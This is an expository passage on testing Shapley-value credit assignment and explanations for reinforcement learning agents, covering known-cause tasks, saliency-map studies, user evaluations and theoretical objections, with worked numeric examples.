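A researcher can test this claim by building a task whose causes are known in advance. Li and colleagues designed their SkillLuck task this way. They predicted that the last action would get no credit on the luck branch, and that the first action would get more credit on the skill branch than on the luck branch. They report that their credits matched both predictions.

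However, the predictions leave out the action most likely to fail the test. In the version that Li and colleagues used for training, the luck branch gives its random reward at the second step, whatever the agent does there. The published replay rules then give the second action the same undeserved credit of about ±3/16 that the last action gets in the simpler version. Averaging credit over many episodes would hide this error, because the positive and negative values cancel. A test with known causes should therefore check every action known to be irrelevant, one episode at a time.

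Another of their tasks, Treasure Hunt, makes a stricter test possible. At each of four steps the agent collects a treasure or skips it, and at the end it earns 1 for each treasure collected. Consider a two-step version in which the agent chooses at random and collects both. The treasures don't interact, so collecting each one should be worth 1/2 more than a coin toss. These are the credits:

| Method | First action | Second action |
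|---|---|---|
| Advantage | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| do-Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Counterfactual Shapley value, published replay rules | 5/8 | 3/8 |

The replay rules give unequal credits because the state records how many treasures the agent has. If a replay skips the first treasure, the agent is in a different state, so the rules redraw its second choice as well. On average, this redraw loses another half a treasure, and the first action gets part of the credit for preventing that loss. This is correct if the agent would have made a fresh choice in the other state, though somebody who built the task with two separate effects would call it a mistake.

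Researchers can also vary the strength of a known cause. When Triantafyllou and colleagues raised a simulated clinician's trust in an AI system, the clinician's share of the effect fell to zero, as it should. For a single recorded episode, researchers can change an action and rerun the rest. This seems to be the most convincing check, but it is easy to misapply it to credit that measures something other than what the rerun tests.

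### When a correct credit fails a test

Take the successful episode of the two-choice example again, with x1 = 1 and x2 = 1. The counterfactual Shapley value of x2 is 3/8. A sceptic switches x2 to 0, reruns the episode and loses the whole reward of 1. The sceptic then tries redrawing x2 at random and loses 1/2 on average. Neither number is 3/8, but the credit is correct:

| Change to the episode | Average loss from changing x2 |
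|---|---|
| Switch x2 to 0 and keep x1 = 1 | 1 |
| Redraw x2 and keep x1 = 1 | 1/2 |
| Redraw x2 after redrawing x1 | 1/4 |

The Shapley value of x2 is the average of 1/2 and 1/4, because x1 is still in place in one joining order and already redrawn in the other. A matching test redraws x1 first with probability 1/2, then compares the returns before and after redrawing x2. Over many repetitions, the average loss in return approaches 3/8.

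The switching test and the Shapley value can also disagree about whether a choice gets any credit, which is more serious than disagreeing about how much. In the episode with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, switching x1 to 0 loses nothing, so the test gives the first choice no credit, but its Shapley value is 1/8.

Different tests can rank the players differently, so comparing only the rankings doesn't solve the problem. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) studies pairs of tests that give their best scores to opposite explanations of the same output. Two common tests are comprehensiveness, which measures how much the output drops when the most important features are missing, and sufficiency, which measures how much it drops when only those features remain.

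For example, suppose an agent's score depends on which of three items it holds:

| Items held | Score |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 10 |
| B and C | 8 |
| A, with or without one other item | 5 |
| B alone, C alone, or nothing | 0 |

Suppose one explanation ranks A as most important and another ranks B. The first does better on sufficiency, because A alone preserves 5 points and B alone preserves none. The second does better on comprehensiveness, because removing B loses 5 points and removing A loses only 2. The Shapley values are 4 for A and 3 each for B and C, so they would pass the sufficiency test and fail the comprehensiveness test even when calculated correctly.

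### Are they true of the agent?

An explanation of what an agent responds to is a claim about its network. The best-known test of such claims concerns saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, first reviewed how researchers had used these maps to explain agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers, and only three of the claims came with any further experiment. Some of the 46 could never be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

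They then tested three hypotheses of their own by changing the state of the game itself instead of blurring pixels:

- In Breakout, the map lights up around a gap in the bricks, which suggests that the agent aims at such tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting became weaker on the left and stronger on the right, although the tunnel was still there.
- In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the map highlights the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it, randomized it or made it count down, with 50 runs of 1,000 steps for each. The agent's rewards changed, usually because it died earlier, but the highlighting stayed much the same. The correlation between the two changes was between 0.04 and 0.27.
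- Also in Amidar, enemies seemed more salient when they were close. Moving the enemies showed almost no relation, with correlations between −0.06 and +0.04.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. Their evidence counts more against people's interpretations of the maps than against the maps themselves. The Breakout agent may respond to a tunnel on one side only. In Amidar, the map correctly showed that the displayed score affected the agent, but its intensity didn't show how much.

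Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, followed with tests that don't depend on human interpretation. They compared five kinds of map on 1,000 states from each of four games. In one test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and measured how much each map changed. A map that stays the same can't depend on what the network learned. Noise Sensitivity maps depended only weakly on the output layer, which makes them doubtful evidence of why the agent chose an action. LIME maps kept similar outlines, perhaps because LIME divides the image into segments before it runs the network.

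Their other test begins with the whole screen covered and uncovers about 1.2 percent of it at a time, starting with the pixels ranked highest in the map. If the map is right, the network's output should recover quickly. Huber and colleagues measured this separately for the Q value and the advantage, and the methods performed quite differently on the two. Explaining why the agent expects a good result is evidently different from explaining why it chose this action. The scores may be somewhat too high, because Huber and colleagues chose each method's settings based on its results on the same kind of test.

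*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual way to check an explanation against an agent's performance. Researchers disturb the features or time steps that the explanation marks as critical and measure how much worse the agent does. Disturbing the same number of features or time steps not marked as critical should make little difference.

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applies both kinds of test to neural networks that plan delivery routes. Disturbing the location that the explanation ranked highest changed the network's decision in 47 to 52 percent of steps. For one network design, this happened about 1.7 times as often in trained networks as in networks with random weights, and for others at least about 3.5 times as often. Three explanation methods had success rates within 2 percentage points of each other even though they emphasized different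 kinds of information, so researchers can use such a test to reject a bad explanation but not to choose between several that pass.

An explanation can also be right about how much a feature matters but wrong about its direction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared Shapley-based scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of altering each feature directly. The scores correlated with the size of the effect at 0.26 to 0.28, but had no reliable relation to its direction. Although the study did not test a reinforcement learning agent, direction also matters in credit assignment because people read negative credit as blame.

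The tests need adapting for Shapley credit. If the vehicle in the road-sign example reads only the arrow, repainting the distance would not affect the turn, so SVERL's credit for the distance fails as a claim about what the program reads. The credit passes a different test, in which an observer has to guess the turn from the distance alone.

Credit for actions may not depend on the agent's network. If the baseline policy always chooses 0, both actions in the successful two-choice episode have a credit of 1/2 whatever policy the agent follows, so randomizing the network's weights would leave these credits unchanged. This is acceptable because the credits describe what the recorded actions did in the environment. With a self-baseline, the credits should change because the network supplies the replacement actions.

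### Do they help people?

An explanation can be true and still leave its reader no wiser. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked 100 people to work out what an agent was trying to do. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward: for eating dots, for eating energy pills and ghosts, for surviving, or for losing a life quickly. Participants saw an explanation of one decision and chose among the four goals, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Each kind of explanation got 400 answers:

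| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

With 400 answers, a guesser's score would typically vary by about 2 percentage points, so the last two results are hard to distinguish from guessing. The chart of expected rewards is the closest of the four to credit, because it splits up the predicted return by time. It did better than chance mainly for the agent whose goal was to lose a life, where 50.5 percent of answers were correct. Only that agent had negative rewards, so participants could identify it by the minus sign alone.

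Saliency maps were misleading, since the most common answer was wrong for every goal. But these maps are meant to show what influenced a single action, not the agent's long-term goal, so this result doesn't show that they were inaccurate.

Towers and colleagues also found that people's ratings of their own understanding of an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. For descriptions of the next action, the more confident answers were less often correct. Asking users whether an explanation helped is therefore a poor substitute for giving them a task. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several such tasks, including predicting the agent's next action, its next subgoal, or what change in the state would make it act differently.

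In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), 29 participants predicted an agent's next move, first without an explanation and then with one. Any improvement could come partly from practice. This is less of a problem when the study compares its explanations with ones written by people and ones from a simple template. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) avoids the problem by randomly dividing 70 participants into a group of 37 who got explanations and a group of 33 who did not. Both groups had to identify what in the agent's surroundings had caused it to fail.

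A similar test could check credit for actions. Participants would see the credits for a failed episode and choose the one action they would change, and a replay would show whether they were right. In the episode with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, x1 gets a credit of 1/8 and x2 gets −3/8, so participants should choose x2, and changing it does earn the reward. Such evidence is still scarce for Shapley explanations of agents, and Beechey and Şimşek name user studies as an essential next step.

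### The objection that there is no neutral way to remove a feature

Some critics argue that Shapley explanations have problems that no amount of careful testing can fix. In 2020 Kumar and colleagues published *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Their central argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A Shapley calculation needs a worth for every subset of features, but a model accepts only complete inputs. The researcher therefore has to fill in the missing features.
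2. One option is to fill them in with values that usually accompany the known ones. A feature that the model ignores can then get credit, and adding a redundant copy of a feature changes how the credit is divided.
3. The other option is to fill them in independently. The model then has to respond to combinations that may never occur.
4. Repairing either option requires knowledge of how the features cause one another, which makes the method more complicated and may not be available.

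If all four premises hold, there is no neutral Shapley value for features. Heskes and colleagues accept most of this, but see the causal knowledge as part of the question. In one of their examples, a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone, and the season affects the temperature. Measure everything as a difference from its average, and suppose that the season has a value of 2, that a season with this value usually brings a temperature of 1, and that today's temperature is 3. The prediction is also 3, and the methods divide it like this:

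| How the missing feature is filled in | Credit of season | Credit of temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 3 |
| From what usually accompanies the known feature | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| By intervention, if season affects temperature | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| By intervention, if the influence ran the other way | 0 | 3 |

Only the intervention-based method distinguishes the last two cases. This is a good reply for someone who knows the causal graph, but it implies that the data alone don't determine the credit.

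The objection only partly applies to credit for actions. A replay need not contain impossible combinations, because the environment generates what follows each replaced action. It can still lead the agent into states it never encountered in training, where its behaviour may be erratic, and the credit then depends on that behaviour. Causal knowledge is still just as necessary, since a simulator doesn't show how the same luck would have affected the results of other actions.

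Splitting one action into several can shift credit, much as adding redundant features can. Suppose that success requires picking up a key and opening a door, and that the baseline policy does neither. Each action gets a credit of 1/2. If the designer splits opening the door into turning the handle and pushing, each of the three necessary actions gets 1/3. The key's credit falls to 1/3 and the door's total rises to 2/3, although the task hasn't changed.

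### Objections to averages

Kumar and colleagues also criticize describing a model with one number per feature. A single average hides how features work together. The same is true for actions, where credits of 3/8 and 3/8 don't show that the reward required both choices. The natural remedy is to report more than the average, such as the variance of the marginal contributions, as Lee and colleagues proposed, or the losses for each coalition when there are only a few coalitions.

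Their doubts about the linearity axiom matter less for actions. It isn't obvious why credit for the sum of two models should be the sum of the credits for each model. But a return is already a sum of rewards, so it makes sense for an action's credit for the return to be the sum of its credits for each reward.

They also argue that Shapley values don't suit what people want from an explanation, such as knowing what to change. Heskes and colleagues reply that people explain an event by comparing it with a more normal alternative, and that a Shapley value does the same if its reference distribution represents what is normal. For actions, the baseline policy is the reference distribution. This reply addresses the complaint about comparison, but it doesn't show which change would have helped.

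Bilodeau and colleagues made that last point precise in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024). Their argument has three premises:

1. The credits add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and they are linear. This is true of Shapley values and of several other methods.
2. The model may be almost any function, as is nearly true of a large neural network.
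3. The user wants to infer something specific about the model's behaviour, such as whether a small increase in one feature would raise the output.

They prove that such an inference can be no better than random guessing. The reason is that very different models can have the same credits. An agent with a single decision shows how. It sets a dial to one of five positions and chooses position 3, and the baseline policy picks a position at random:

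| Position of the dial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in task A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Reward in task B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The average reward is 1 in both tasks, so the agent's choice has a credit of 2 − 1 = 1 in both. Turning the dial up by one position would increase the reward by 1 in task A and reduce it by 2 in task B, but you can't tell from the credit whether the change would help or hurt. The objection therefore applies to actions too. It also applies to advantages as well as Shapley values, because position 3 has an advantage of 1 in both tasks for an agent that chooses at random.

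Credits can still be informative despite the theorem. In a single decision between two actions with no randomness, a positive credit means the other action would have been worse. A credit also measures exactly how the choice compares with the average. The theorem shows only that credits can't be relied on to answer other questions about a model that could be almost anything.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then querying the model directly. For actions, that means replaying the episode with the dial at 4. This takes one run if nothing is random, whereas an exact Shapley calculation for a long episode takes an enormous number of runs. But direct replays don't divide credit for a joint result. In the successful two-choice episode, switching either action loses the whole reward of 1, so finding each action's share still requires a rule for dividing it.
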